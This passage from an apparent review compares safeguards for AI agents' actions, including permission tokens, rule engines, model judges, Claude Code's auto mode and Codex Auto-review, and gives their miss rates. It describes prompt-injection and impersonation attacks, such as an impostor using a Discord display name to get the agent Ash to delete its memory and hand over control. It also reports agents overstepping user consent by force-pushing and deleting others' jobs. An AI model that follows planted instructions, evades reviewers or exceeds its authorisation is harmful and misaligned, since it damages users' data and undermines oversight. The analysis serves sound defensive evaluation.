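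An earlier version of the deletion check had a more serious fault. It compared only the text of the path with the permitted folder, so it missed symbolic links, which are shortcuts inside the folder that lead to other parts of the disk. Agents tried to delete files through such a link 34 times. The earlier check would have allowed every attempt, whereas the improved check followed the link and denied them all. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that its own rule engine can likewise give the same answer every time without being correct.

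Unlike the first 750 trials, the other 600 used a model. Agents made 83 attempts to delete something outside a token's scope, and another 123 when an attacker had requested a deletion in a note and no token existed. The monitor denied them all. These trials are more informative than the first 750 because they tested the code on paths that models had written. Across all 1,350 trials, no file outside a token's scope was deleted.

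The signature check covers only memory, so an attacker can still plant instructions in a tool's output. Leong's prototype has not been tested with stolen tokens, a stolen signing key or simultaneous requests.

### Authorised parties making improper requests

In 42 of the trials, a legitimate tool had signed a note that contained an attacker's request to delete files, and the host held a token for the folder containing them. The agent deleted files in 31 of these trials. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so in all 14 of their trials, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 3 of its 14.

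A short output limit can make a model look both safer and less useful than it is, so Claude's lower number does not necessarily reflect caution. The test software had limited the length of Claude's replies, and in a repeat with the same limit, many replies ended before Claude could finish a tool call. With a higher limit, Claude deleted files in eight trials, bringing the total to 36, and the number of legitimate deletion requests that led to a deletion rose from 120 to 144 of 150.

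Both of the monitor's checks worked. The signature correctly identified the tool that wrote the note, and the token permitted deletions in that folder. But a token doesn't include the reason for a deletion, so the monitor can't distinguish a deletion the user wants from one an attacker requested. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem again, although the token limits the damage to one folder.

Kodathala's gateway has the same gap. If the policy permits a destructive action, the gateway allows it whether the owner orders it or planted text triggers it while the owner is the verified user. The gateway can also approve a series of calls that are harmful only in combination.

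Narrower permissions reduce the possible damage. If Leong's token had named three temporary files instead of a folder, the attacker could have deleted only those three. In the banking test, the attacker's instructions arrived while the real user was logged in, so an identity check couldn't distinguish them from the user's own, but a check against the list of payees could. However, narrow permissions require someone to predict what a task will need, and the first payment to a new payee failed because the payee wasn't on the list.

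Basing permission on the source of a request can also block legitimate requests. In another of Leong's tests, rules about which sources could request a privileged action reduced attack success from 18.5% to 0% of 750 trials, but the strictest setting blocked every legitimate privileged request from a user or a tool.

A reasoning guardrail could assess whether a deletion serves the user's request, which neither a signature nor a token establishes. Leong didn't test one on these 42 trials. To have a fair chance, the guardrail would need the user's actual instructions. It would also have to either read the attacker's note or assess the deletion without information about what prompted it.

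### AgentTrust's rules and judges

Yang's *AgentTrust* compared rules and model judges directly. It tested both on 189 actions that Yang had not used when writing the rules. A second annotator labelled the actions independently, with good agreement. Both the rules and the judges could allow an action, allow it with a warning, hold it for human review or block it.

| Checker | Exact verdict correct | Acceptable actions flagged | Dangerous actions missed |
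|---|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 48.1% | 22.4% | 52.9% |
| Rules with the added pack | 56.1% | 22.4% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 1.7% | 4.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.1% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.6% | 6.9% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek | 69.8% | 31.0% | 5.7% |

"Flagged" includes actions that a checker allowed with a warning, and "missed" includes dangerous actions that received only a warning. Three of the four judges that Yang calls strong scored between 83.6% and 85.2%. The fourth, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored 75.7%, though Yang gives the higher range for all four.

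The percentages imply that the test had 58 acceptable actions and 87 dangerous ones. The original rules missed 46 dangerous actions, the larger set of rules missed 29, and Opus 4.8 missed four. Accuracy counts only exact verdicts, so its rise from 48% to 56% understates how much the added rules helped. The gap between the rules and the best judges is still much too large to be due to chance.

The choice of actions partly determines whether the comparison is fair. On a different set of 630 actions, closer to the threats Yang's rules covered, the rules were right 95.4% of the time and the best judge 91.0%. Yang had revised the rules before that test, which gave them an advantage. The set of 189 favours the judges because about half its actions are attacks that look like ordinary work. Neither set represents the traffic a company would see.

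The rules also matched only the text of an action, although a company could give them more information. A model given only the command can't distinguish a harmful command from an identical harmless one either, so the judges must have used details that did differ, such as where the data was going. A rule could check some of those details against company records, but it would still have trouble when an attacker sends stolen data to an approved storage service, as in another of Yang's examples.

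Nobody wrote actions specifically to mislead the judges, so their miss rates could rise against an attacker who did. The low false-alarm rates are also uncertain, because 1.7% is one action out of 58 and the true rate could be as high as about 9%.

The test is good evidence that strong models interpret unfamiliar commands better than text-matching rules do. It doesn't compare models with rules that can use a company's records.

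Combining the rules with a model's judgment worked best on familiar actions. Yang let Sonnet 4.6 make the rules' verdict stricter only when its confidence was high. On the set of 630, this cut the miss rate from 6.1% to 0.9%, while the share of acceptable actions flagged stayed at 2.1%. On the set of 189, this kind of combination was right about 78% of the time, less often than the best judges alone, because it kept the rules' false alarms. Yang set the confidence thresholds by hand and reports the best result for each set, so a new deployment might do worse.

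Yang also reports that the system never blocked an acceptable action outright. But it could hold one for review, which stops the work until a person approves the action.

### A policy written by a model and enforced by code

In Conseca, a prototype by Tsai and Bagdasarian, a model writes a policy for each task without reading incoming emails, and code enforces that policy. In a May 2025 talk, they gave the example of Alice, who asks her agent to read her unread emails and forward any about urgent vulnerabilities to the engineer on call.

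From Alice's request, descriptions of the tools, and trusted information such as usernames and email addresses, the model writes a policy that forbids deleting emails and creating folders, and permits sending an email under three conditions:

- The sender is Alice.
- The recipient has an address at the company, work.com.
- The subject contains the word "urgent".

Each rule comes with an explanation in ordinary English. The agent then reads the emails and proposes commands, and a short Python program checks each command against the policy. If the program denies a command, it returns that rule's explanation so that the agent can try something else. The agent gives up after repeated denials, ten at most.

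The first error comes from missing information. Alice named one recipient, the engineer on call, but nothing in the trusted information identified that person, so the policy lets the agent email anyone at the company. The planted email in the researchers' security test asked the agent to forward messages about urgent vulnerabilities to an employee's work address. Alice's policy would allow this if the subject contained "urgent".

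The model can also make an error when it writes the policy as code. According to the explanation, the recipient must be on the list of work email addresses, but the code accepts any address that contains the company's domain, even if other text follows it. Someone who read only the explanation before approving the policy would have approved a broader rule than the one described. Tsai and Bagdasarian rely on experts to check that the explanations and the code match.

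Alice wanted emails about urgent vulnerabilities, but the policy only checks whether the subject contains the word "urgent". The agent writes the subject, so a misled agent could add "urgent" to any message. The policy doesn't restrict the email's body, so the agent could also include unrelated private information.

The code will enforce these mistakes as reliably as the correct parts of the policy. An attacker can't change the policy by emailing Alice, which is an advantage over a judge that reads the inbox. But the attacker doesn't need to change the policy if it already allows what they want. Adding the on-call rota to the trusted information would let the model name a single recipient, which would remove the first error but not the other two.

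Generated policies can also be too strict. In tests, Conseca sometimes denied steps that weren't essential to a task, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary to it, and the agent failed to find another way. Writing a policy can take several seconds per task, although the checks that follow don't need a model. The researchers suggest storing policies for common tasks.

### Time, money and completed work

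*NOMOS* (2026) measured how much time a model judge adds. It used its own reconstruction of PolicyGuard, in which a model reads the whole conversation before every action that changes data. Across 250 simulated conversations with an airline's customers, the model ran 347 times and increased the average running time by 74%. A check in ordinary code took microseconds. The paper was presenting a competing code-based check, which may have biased the comparison, but the difference is too large for that bias to matter much. In Kodathala's tests, a gateway decision took at most 0.03 milliseconds, compared with 1.1 to 12.5 seconds for a call to the agent's model.

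A model judge also uses tokens for every decision. Yang tried to reduce this use by turning some of the judge's verdicts into new rules, but in a simulation, the share of actions that needed the judge fell only from 50% to 44%. Reusing the verdict from the most similar earlier action was correct only about 58% of the time on the harder cases, because harmful and harmless actions often looked alike.

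Rules don't always reduce how much work an agent completes. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) checked every tool call against a policy written in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In simulated customer-service tasks, agents running on five Qwen models made at least 33 forbidden calls without the check and none with it. When the system told agents which rule they had broken, their success rate didn't change significantly. Four of the five models completed more tasks with this feedback than with a bare refusal.

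*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that small checks on a tool call's arguments and the database can increase task success. The checks blocked calls that would have made the task impossible by changing the data. Rules suit customer-service tests particularly well because the policy is fixed and the database contains most of the relevant facts.

A model can be a useful policy checker when software prepares its input. *ToolGuardian* reports that an open-source reasoning model did well at this task when it received facts in a standard form, explicit policy guidance and a fixed format for its answer. The paper still recommends a written policy that people can test and audit separately.

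The table below gives the main results for each approach. Each row comes from different tests, so the figures don't rank the approaches.

| Approach | What it caught | What it missed | What it cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules about identity and permissions | Every dangerous call in Kodathala's eight scenarios; all 83 deletion attempts outside a token's scope in Leong's tests | Attackers' requests within a valid token's scope, which led to deletions in 31 of 42 trials | At most 0.03 milliseconds per gateway decision; a legitimate first payment blocked |
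| Rules that match an action's text | Two-thirds of dangerous actions, with Yang's added rules | One-third of dangerous actions | 22.4% of acceptable actions flagged; someone has to write and update the rules |
| Content classifier | Four of Kodathala's eight attacks | The other four, which were phrased as ordinary requests | No measurement of false alarms or time |
| Reasoning by the agent itself | Three to eight of the eight attacks, for the 14 models that completed Kodathala's test | Up to five of the eight | No extra software; results vary widely between models |
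| Reasoning by a separate judge | 95.4% of dangerous actions, with Opus 4.8 in Yang's test | 4.6% of dangerous actions | 1.7% of acceptable actions flagged; 74% more running time with a different judge in *NOMOS* |
| Policy written by a model and enforced by code | Forwarding requested by a planted email, in all but one of Tsai and Bagdasarian's tasks | Anything a policy wrongly permits, such as forwarding to any colleague in Alice's case | 12.0 of 20 tasks completed, compared with 14.0 without a policy; seconds to write each policy |

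## Measurements from Claude Code's auto mode

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks the developer before most actions. In auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions. Auto mode is the best-documented product of this kind, because Anthropic has published its design and error rates and outside researchers have tested it.

Auto mode spread quickly. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced it as a research preview for customers on one business plan. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default on most of its subscriptions. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), based on a check of the software on 12 November, reports that interactive sessions on every plan now start in auto mode. In October, Anthropic also announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps, but its published measurements cover only Claude Code.

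### Which actions reach the reviewer

As Anthropic described the design in March 2026, each action goes through these checks in order:

1. **Fixed rules.** Code allows tools that can't change anything, such as text search, and applies any rules the user has set.
2. **Edits inside the project.** The agent may change files in the project folder without review, because the developer can inspect the changes later in version control.
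3. **Fast filter.** For everything else, including shell commands and web requests, the reviewing model gives a one-word verdict. Its instructions tell it to err on the side of blocking.
4. **Written reasoning.** If the filter flags an action, the model reads the same material again, reasons in words and makes the final decision.

When Claude Code enters auto mode, it suspends any user rule broad enough to allow arbitrary code, such as one that approves every Python command, because such rules would let the most damaging commands run without reaching the reviewer. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a particular test, still apply.

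The reviewer's policy is a prompt with three parts that an organisation can edit: the systems it trusts, the actions to block and the exceptions. Under this policy, the reviewer should judge what an action does, whatever the command looks like. For example, if the agent writes a script and then runs it, the reviewer should judge the script.

Anthropic's configuration guide divides the block rules into soft ones, which a user's explicit request can override, and hard ones, which it can't. Both are sentences that a model interprets, so even a hard rule depends on the model applying it correctly. For actions that must never run, the guide recommends a deny rule in code, which takes effect before the reviewer runs. Deny rules match text, so a rule for one form of a command can miss the same command written with extra options.

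When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In the March design, an unattended run ended at that point. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the blocked action doesn't run, but an unattended agent can keep working and proposing actions, so the threshold now limits repeated attempts only when a person is present. If the reviewer fails to return a verdict, Claude Code denies the action.

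### What the reviewer reads

The reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that neither the agent's arguments nor planted text can influence it directly. In Anthropic's tests, a version that also received the agent's prose and tool results was worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. Anthropic's explanation is that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves the reviewer less affected by the agent's framing.

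The restriction also removes facts the reviewer may need, and Anthropic has since had Claude Code itself supply some of them. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for such work and reports the result to the reviewer. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private. These facts come from code, so the agent can't invent them.

The reviewer now also reads the project's instruction file. This helps when the file contains a rule such as "never force push", but the file is often in a shared repository, where other contributors can edit it. Claude Code does not load auto mode's settings from project files because that would let a repository supply its own permissions.

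Auto mode mostly avoids the problem of false identity because it treats whoever is typing as the user. The problem returns when the agent delegates work to a subagent. In the subagent's conversation, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so every task looks authorised. The reviewer checks the task before delegation, while it can still compare it with the user's request, and reviews the subagent's actions again when the work comes back.

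Limits that users state in conversation are less secure than rules. If someone types "don't push", the reviewer should block pushes until they lift the restriction. But the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check, and Anthropic warns that the restriction can disappear when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the reviewer on three sets of actions. The first was 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work. The second was 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user had authorised, for example by using a password it happened to find. The third was 1,000 artificial attempts to send private data outside the company.

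| | False blocks, ordinary work | Misses, overeager actions | Misses, artificial data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The miss rate rose when Anthropic added reasoning. The reasoning stage receives only actions that the filter has flagged, and it can either confirm the block or lift it. It can't catch actions the filter let through, so adding it can only raise the miss rate or leave it unchanged, however well the model reasons. The increase therefore doesn't show that reasoning is worse than a quick answer.

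A fairer measure is how well the second stage separates acceptable actions from unacceptable ones among those the filter flagged, and it does this well. Going by the table, it released about 95% of the acceptable actions, about 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the data leaks. Testing whether reasoning beats a quick verdict would require running the reasoning stage on every action and comparing its results with the filter's at the same false-block rate. Anthropic hasn't published that comparison.

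The 17% figure corresponds to 9 misses out of 52, and with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of actions out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs, although it doesn't say so.

There are also reasons to think the 17% may be too low. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out any overstep that nobody noticed. Anthropic also used this test set to tune the filter and decide what the reviewer should read, and a system usually does better on the cases used to adjust it than on new ones.

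The false-block rate comes only from Anthropic's employees working on Anthropic's systems. By default, the reviewer trusts only the current project folder and the repositories connected to it, so a company that hasn't described its own servers and storage is likely to see more false blocks.

### Consent that doesn't cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed set of code changes), and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the history of a shared branch. Force-pushing is one way to clean up, but the request doesn't show that the user accepted losing the old history. The reviewer can also mistake the user's approval of an earlier, similar action for consent to the new one.

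The reviewer correctly blocks some requests of this kind. In Anthropic's example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode should block this because the job might belong to someone else.

Better authentication wouldn't prevent these authorisation mistakes, because both the user and the request are genuine. The reviewer has to decide how much a short, informal sentence permits, and the argument from context is that a language model should do this kind of interpretation.

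In March, Anthropic reported that every prompt change it had tried had drawbacks that outweighed its benefits. Under its current documentation, a user who wants to lift a block must name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that the agent will overwrite, so "You can force-push" isn't enough. The August measurements don't include a new result for the 52 overeager actions, so it isn't clear how much this stricter standard has reduced this kind of miss.

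### Ten dangerous actions in 10,000

The error rates are easier to interpret as counts. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, 10 of which are dangerous. The number 10 is an assumption, since Anthropic doesn't report how common dangerous actions are. Applying the March rates gives these averages:

| | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
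| Fast filter alone | 9.3 | 0.7 | 849 |
| Filter, then reasoning | 8.3 | 1.7 | 40 |

The full system catches about 8 of the 10 dangerous actions and blocks about 40 acceptable ones, so roughly one block in six is correct. With the filter alone, about one block in 92 would be correct. Adding reasoning to the filter lets through one more dangerous action but avoids about 800 false blocks.

That is a reasonable tradeoff for routine programming, where a dangerous action may destroy an afternoon's work and hundreds of false blocks would lead users to turn the reviewer off. It makes less sense if one of the 10 actions would delete a customer database. A false block also does fairly little harm in auto mode, because the agent usually finds another way to continue.

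The 17% is uncertain, so the number caught could be anywhere from 7 to 9. The share of blocks that are correct also depends heavily on the assumed number of dangerous actions. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, there would be almost 50 false blocks for every correct one.

In *Running auto mode in production*, which presents the experience of Gusto and other customers on Anthropic's behalf, Vorwerck (2026) reports that about 10% of Gusto's recent session transcripts included a block and treats this as evidence that the reviewer is useful. But by the same arithmetic, at a false-block rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 acceptable actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block. Readers can't tell how much protection Gusto's blocks provided without knowing how many were correct.

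### Approval fatigue

Whether auto mode improves safety depends on what it replaces. With manual approval, people who receive many requests can stop reading them, a problem called approval fatigue. Anthropic reported that users approved 93% of permission requests in March 2026 and 97% in August. Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But Anthropic also found that users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object to some things when they read them.

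Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off. Similarly, OpenAI found that a sizeable minority of its own staff had allowed its coding agent to run any command beginning with "python".

To measure how well people review commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They did coding work in a test environment, and knew they were being evaluated but not for what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases (89%).

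Auto mode blocked 137 of the 143 commands that testers refused, as well as 800 that testers approved. Requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would therefore have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain the drop, but people who click through requests quickly would also reach the fiftieth sooner, so they may account for more of the later responses.

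Anthropic paid for the study and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they were probably less careful than a developer whose own files were at risk. The commands were clearly dangerous, unlike many overeager actions, so the 89% is a poor guide to harder cases. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used or how many acceptable ones auto mode blocked in the same sessions.

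Still, a careful developer would need to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as these testers to match auto mode. The study is strong evidence that a model reviews obvious dangers better than a person clicking through routine requests. It is much weaker evidence about how a model compares with an expert who has time to examine one important change. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, agreed in August that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

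### Evidence from real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual and auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. It used only accounts whose owners had agreed to such analysis. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions.

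This evidence is more realistic than the study with testers, since the users had real projects and could suffer real losses. It is weaker evidence about cause, because users chose their own mode. An engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when working on live infrastructure and checks each action himself. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more dangerous work and more harm, even if manual review is no worse than auto mode at preventing harm.

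Selecting only flagged sessions could also distort the comparison. If auto mode sessions were flagged more often for something trivial, the share of flagged sessions with serious harm would look smaller, even though the number of harmful sessions hadn't changed. Comparing all sessions, with similar tasks in each group, would avoid both problems.

### Apollo Research's pilot

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested auto mode in a two-week pilot with Anthropic. It inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared the ones that succeeded. Anthropic then strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a repository was public. Apollo tested the new version on further attacks that Anthropic never had access to.

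On these new attacks, auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic had not been shown these new attacks, so the improvement is unlikely to come from simply patching the examples it had seen. The pilot also supports giving a reviewer reliable facts from the host, because those facts helped the reviewer judge attacks that nobody had used to improve it.

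Anthropic published the results itself and didn't report how the changes affected false blocks, which matters because a reviewer can miss fewer attacks just by blocking more actions. Anthropic also warns against reading 7% as a miss rate for ordinary work, because the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

### Codex Auto-review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI designed and tested it. Codex normally works in a sandbox that limits it to reading files, editing an approved folder and running commands without network access. When it requests an action outside those limits, a second Codex agent reviews the request. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, lists what the review policy denies, including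 sending secrets to untrusted destinations, searching for passwords and causing serious damage that may be irreversible.

The main difference from auto mode is that Codex runs unreviewed actions inside a boundary that code enforces. OpenAI says Auto-review changes only who answers requests to cross this boundary and doesn't widen it. Auto mode can run with a sandbox but doesn't require one.

In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. The reviewer approved 713 of them and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

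OpenAI's approval rate of 99.1% isn't directly comparable with Anthropic's false-block rate. OpenAI measured it on requests that users had approved, so the reviewer disagreed with the user on the other 0.9%. If users approve too readily, some of those denials were correct.

On artificial test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injection attacks in three categories. The second figure falls to 90.2% across all attack categories, including deletion and tampering. Trębacz and colleagues consider most of the additional attacks it missed too minor to count as failures. They work at OpenAI, and no outside group took part in these measurements. They also report that attackers in their tests sometimes misled the reviewer into approving commands the user hadn't authorised, and that the reviewer never sees harm done inside the sandbox.

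### The prompt injection comparison

Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to compare the two products' resistance to prompt injection. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, kept them from Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm, such as fraud or the theft of private data.

| Agent and setting | Successful attacks |
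|---|---|
| Three Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
| The same models, permission checks off | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, full access | 19.03% |

The zero result is weak evidence of how well auto mode's reviewer works, because the Claude models already resisted nearly every attack with permission checks off. Their 0.09% rate corresponds to about two successes in 2,160 attempts, which left the reviewer almost nothing to prevent. The test is more informative about Auto-review, which was associated with a fall from 137 successful attacks to 42 out of 720.

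A result of zero successes is also compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%. This bound counts each of the 72 scenarios once, because ten runs of one scenario are closer to one test repeated than to ten separate tests.

Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that it left out of the results. This made the attacks new to every model in the comparison, but a determined attacker would optimise against the model they intended to attack. The tests also used Trajectory Labs' own browser connection, without the safeguards in either company's browser extension. Anthropic describes the results as measuring the underlying models more than complete products. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the comparison, and that version may produce a different result.

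Willison asked for more independent confirmation of the injection result. Later that month, *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) described a security researcher's report of an attack that the researcher estimated got past auto mode 80% of the time.

### The test on ambiguous instructions

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode independently in April 2026. Their paper, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, is the source of a widely reported figure of 81% misses. They wrote 128 prompts for four maintenance tasks, such as deleting old branches and restarting services. Each prompt made the user's general intention clear but left some doubt about which objects the agent could change, how many, or how risky the change was.

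The agents made 253 changes. According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a news article about the paper, Claude Opus judged whether each change was authorised and people checked its judgements. Of the 142 that weren't authorised, auto mode allowed 115, or 81.0% (with a 95% interval from 73.8% to 87.4%). The published totals and percentages imply the following breakdown:

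| | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the reviewer checked | 27 | 64 | 22 | 47 |
| File edits that skipped the reviewer | 0 | 51 | 0 | 42 |

Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% comes from the 51 unauthorised file edits, which the reviewer never checked. When the expected command-line tool wasn't available, agents often made the change by editing files that recorded the system's state. Auto mode allowed these edits because the files were in the project folder.

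How often this would happen outside the test depends on how a company stores its data. Editing a file in a project folder won't usually cancel a job on a real cluster, but some companies keep files in their repositories that control live systems, and an unreviewed edit to one of those could affect the system it controls. Anthropic's current documentation describes a partial remedy, in which the reviewer checks such edits when the agent commits or pushes them and blocks changes that would leak secrets or increase what a deployment exposes.

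Without the file edits, the miss rate is still 70.3%. The reviewer blocked 30% of the unauthorised changes it checked and 32% of the authorised ones, so on these tasks a block did not indicate that the agent had exceeded its authorisation. The reviewer did far better on Anthropic's own test sets, so the poor result is probably due to the tasks.

In this benchmark, authorised and unauthorised changes often looked alike. For example, two branches might have similar names, with only one covered by the user's request. The reviewer didn't see the results of the agent's tools, which might have shown who owned each branch, so it often lacked the information needed to tell whether a change was authorised. It seems to have relied on general signs of danger instead. Auto mode missed 94.4% of unauthorised changes when the prompt concerned a single object, but 77.6% when it covered the most objects.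 False blocks rose from 9.2% in low-risk settings to 34.8% in high-risk ones.

The two miss rates also measure different things. Anthropic's 52 actions were alarming enough for somebody to refuse or flag them. Ji and colleagues counted every change outside the authorised scope, including minor ones a user might never have noticed. They attribute the higher figure to "a fundamentally different workload" and don't claim that it contradicts Anthropic's.

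Neither figure is a general miss rate for auto mode. The 17% is a better guide for users who give clear instructions and worry about conspicuous mistakes, and the 81% is a warning for users who give an agent vague instructions about shared systems. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark by some of the same researchers, suggests that vague instructions cause many oversteps. It tested Claude Code, Codex and a third coding agent on 69 kinds of maintenance task, with approvals switched off. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong object or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model. A team that gives agents vague instructions could have far more than 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, as well as a higher miss rate.

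The April test used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and came before the changes that followed Apollo's pilot. The default reviewer is now Claude Sonnet 5, so auto mode may now do better. Recent comparisons can also mislead readers about the current product. For example, *Shall We Approve?* (2026) ran auto mode's rules with a GPT-5.6 model as the reviewer. Users can now choose a different reviewer, and the published error rates may not apply to it.

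## Failures seen in live systems

The designers of the tests described so far knew which requests were improper and could count every mistake. In a live system, people choose their own requests, and a failure may go unnoticed until it has done harm. Two cases from 2026 show such failures. In one, researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead agents that had working email accounts and control of their own machines. In the other, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support assistant.

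Cases like these show that a failure can happen but not how often, because calculating a miss rate also requires a count of the improper requests that the system refused. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) states that it wasn't meant to estimate failure rates, and it doesn't document every unsuccessful attack. Meta counted the accounts that attackers had probably entered, but its notices don't give the number of failed attempts. Failures also attract more attention than correct refusals, so published cases usually make a system look worse than it is.

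### Six agents and what they could do

Shapira and colleagues ran their agents on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to memory, tools and messaging services. Four agents, named Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn, used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The other two, Doug and Mira, used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

Each agent had its own virtual machine, separate from the researchers' personal computers, and communicated by email and on Discord, a group chat service. The researchers put no restrictions on the agents' tools. Each agent could run any shell command, in some cases with administrator rights, and edit every file in its workspace, including its own operating instructions.

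Every agent had an owner, who set it up and controlled its machine. Everyone else was a non-owner. OpenClaw added text to the model's context identifying the owner. Apart from that text and the conversation, the agents had no reliable way to tell an owner from a non-owner, so whether a non-owner's request went ahead depended on the model's judgement.

Twenty AI researchers took part in a study by Shapira and colleagues in early 2026. The study reports eleven case studies, most of them failures, and five more in which an attack didn't work as planned. The software was immature, and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Shapira and colleagues present the study as an early warning about this kind of agent rather than an assessment of a finished product.

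### The false owner

Ash belonged to a researcher named Chris. Someone other than Chris repeatedly asked Ash for sensitive information about other users. Ash treated the requests as suspicious, refused to deal further with that person and referred such requests to Chris.

The non-owner then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. A Discord account keeps the same user ID when its display name changes. Ash noticed that the ID belonged to the person it had already refused and refused again.

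The non-owner, still using the name Chris, then opened a new private channel with Ash. The account and its ID were the same, but in the new channel Ash had no access to the earlier conversation or its own suspicions. It concluded from the display name and the tone of the messages that it was talking to its owner, and checked nothing else.

Ash's refusal in the first channel probably depended only on having seen one ID under two names. That mismatch exposed the name change without Ash needing to know Chris's real ID. In the new channel, Ash saw one name and one ID, so it had no mismatch to notice.

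The impostor asked for a system shutdown, and Ash began preparing one. Ash then followed further instructions to delete the files that held its memory, tool settings, character and records of its dealings with people. It also accepted a new name and new instructions that gave someone else administrative access. The paper is slightly inconsistent about the files, since one caption describes Ash modifying them and saving the changes, but in both versions an outsider took control of the agent.

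Several researchers had already tried and failed to impersonate the owner. A tester who stopped there would have wrongly concluded that Ash resisted identity spoofing. After the two weeks ended, a researcher used the same method to pose as Chris again and reported an invented emergency, accusing a fictitious man of planning violence. Ash emailed the accusation to its contacts, and several of them asked about it within minutes.

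### How far a fixed ID helps

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent Discord ID into the agent's standing instructions. Ash could then have compared the impostor's ID with Chris's in any channel, regardless of what it remembered from earlier conversations. They warn that this works only on a platform with stable IDs. Ash also received email, where a Discord ID can't identify the sender, and an agent that works across many services may have no single identifier to check.

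Ash could also edit its own instructions, so anyone who misled it by another route might have persuaded it to replace the ID. The model would still be making the comparison itself, and could skip that step or get it wrong. Code in the host could make the comparison instead, like the gateway that Kodathala tested on incidents from this study.

Shapira and colleagues count the spoofing case among the fundamental problems of language models, because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens. That classification seems wrong. Discord supplied the true user ID in both channels, so ordinary code that compared the IDs would have stopped the impostor without any change to the model.

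The paper's argument fits another of its cases better. A non-owner persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server. Ash saved a link to the document in its memory, but the non-owner could still edit the document. When the non-owner added a list of banned members and asked Ash to enforce it, Ash removed people from the server, including researchers in the study. The non-owner also added invented holidays with their own rules of behaviour, and on one of these Ash tried to manipulate other agents into shutting down. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked.

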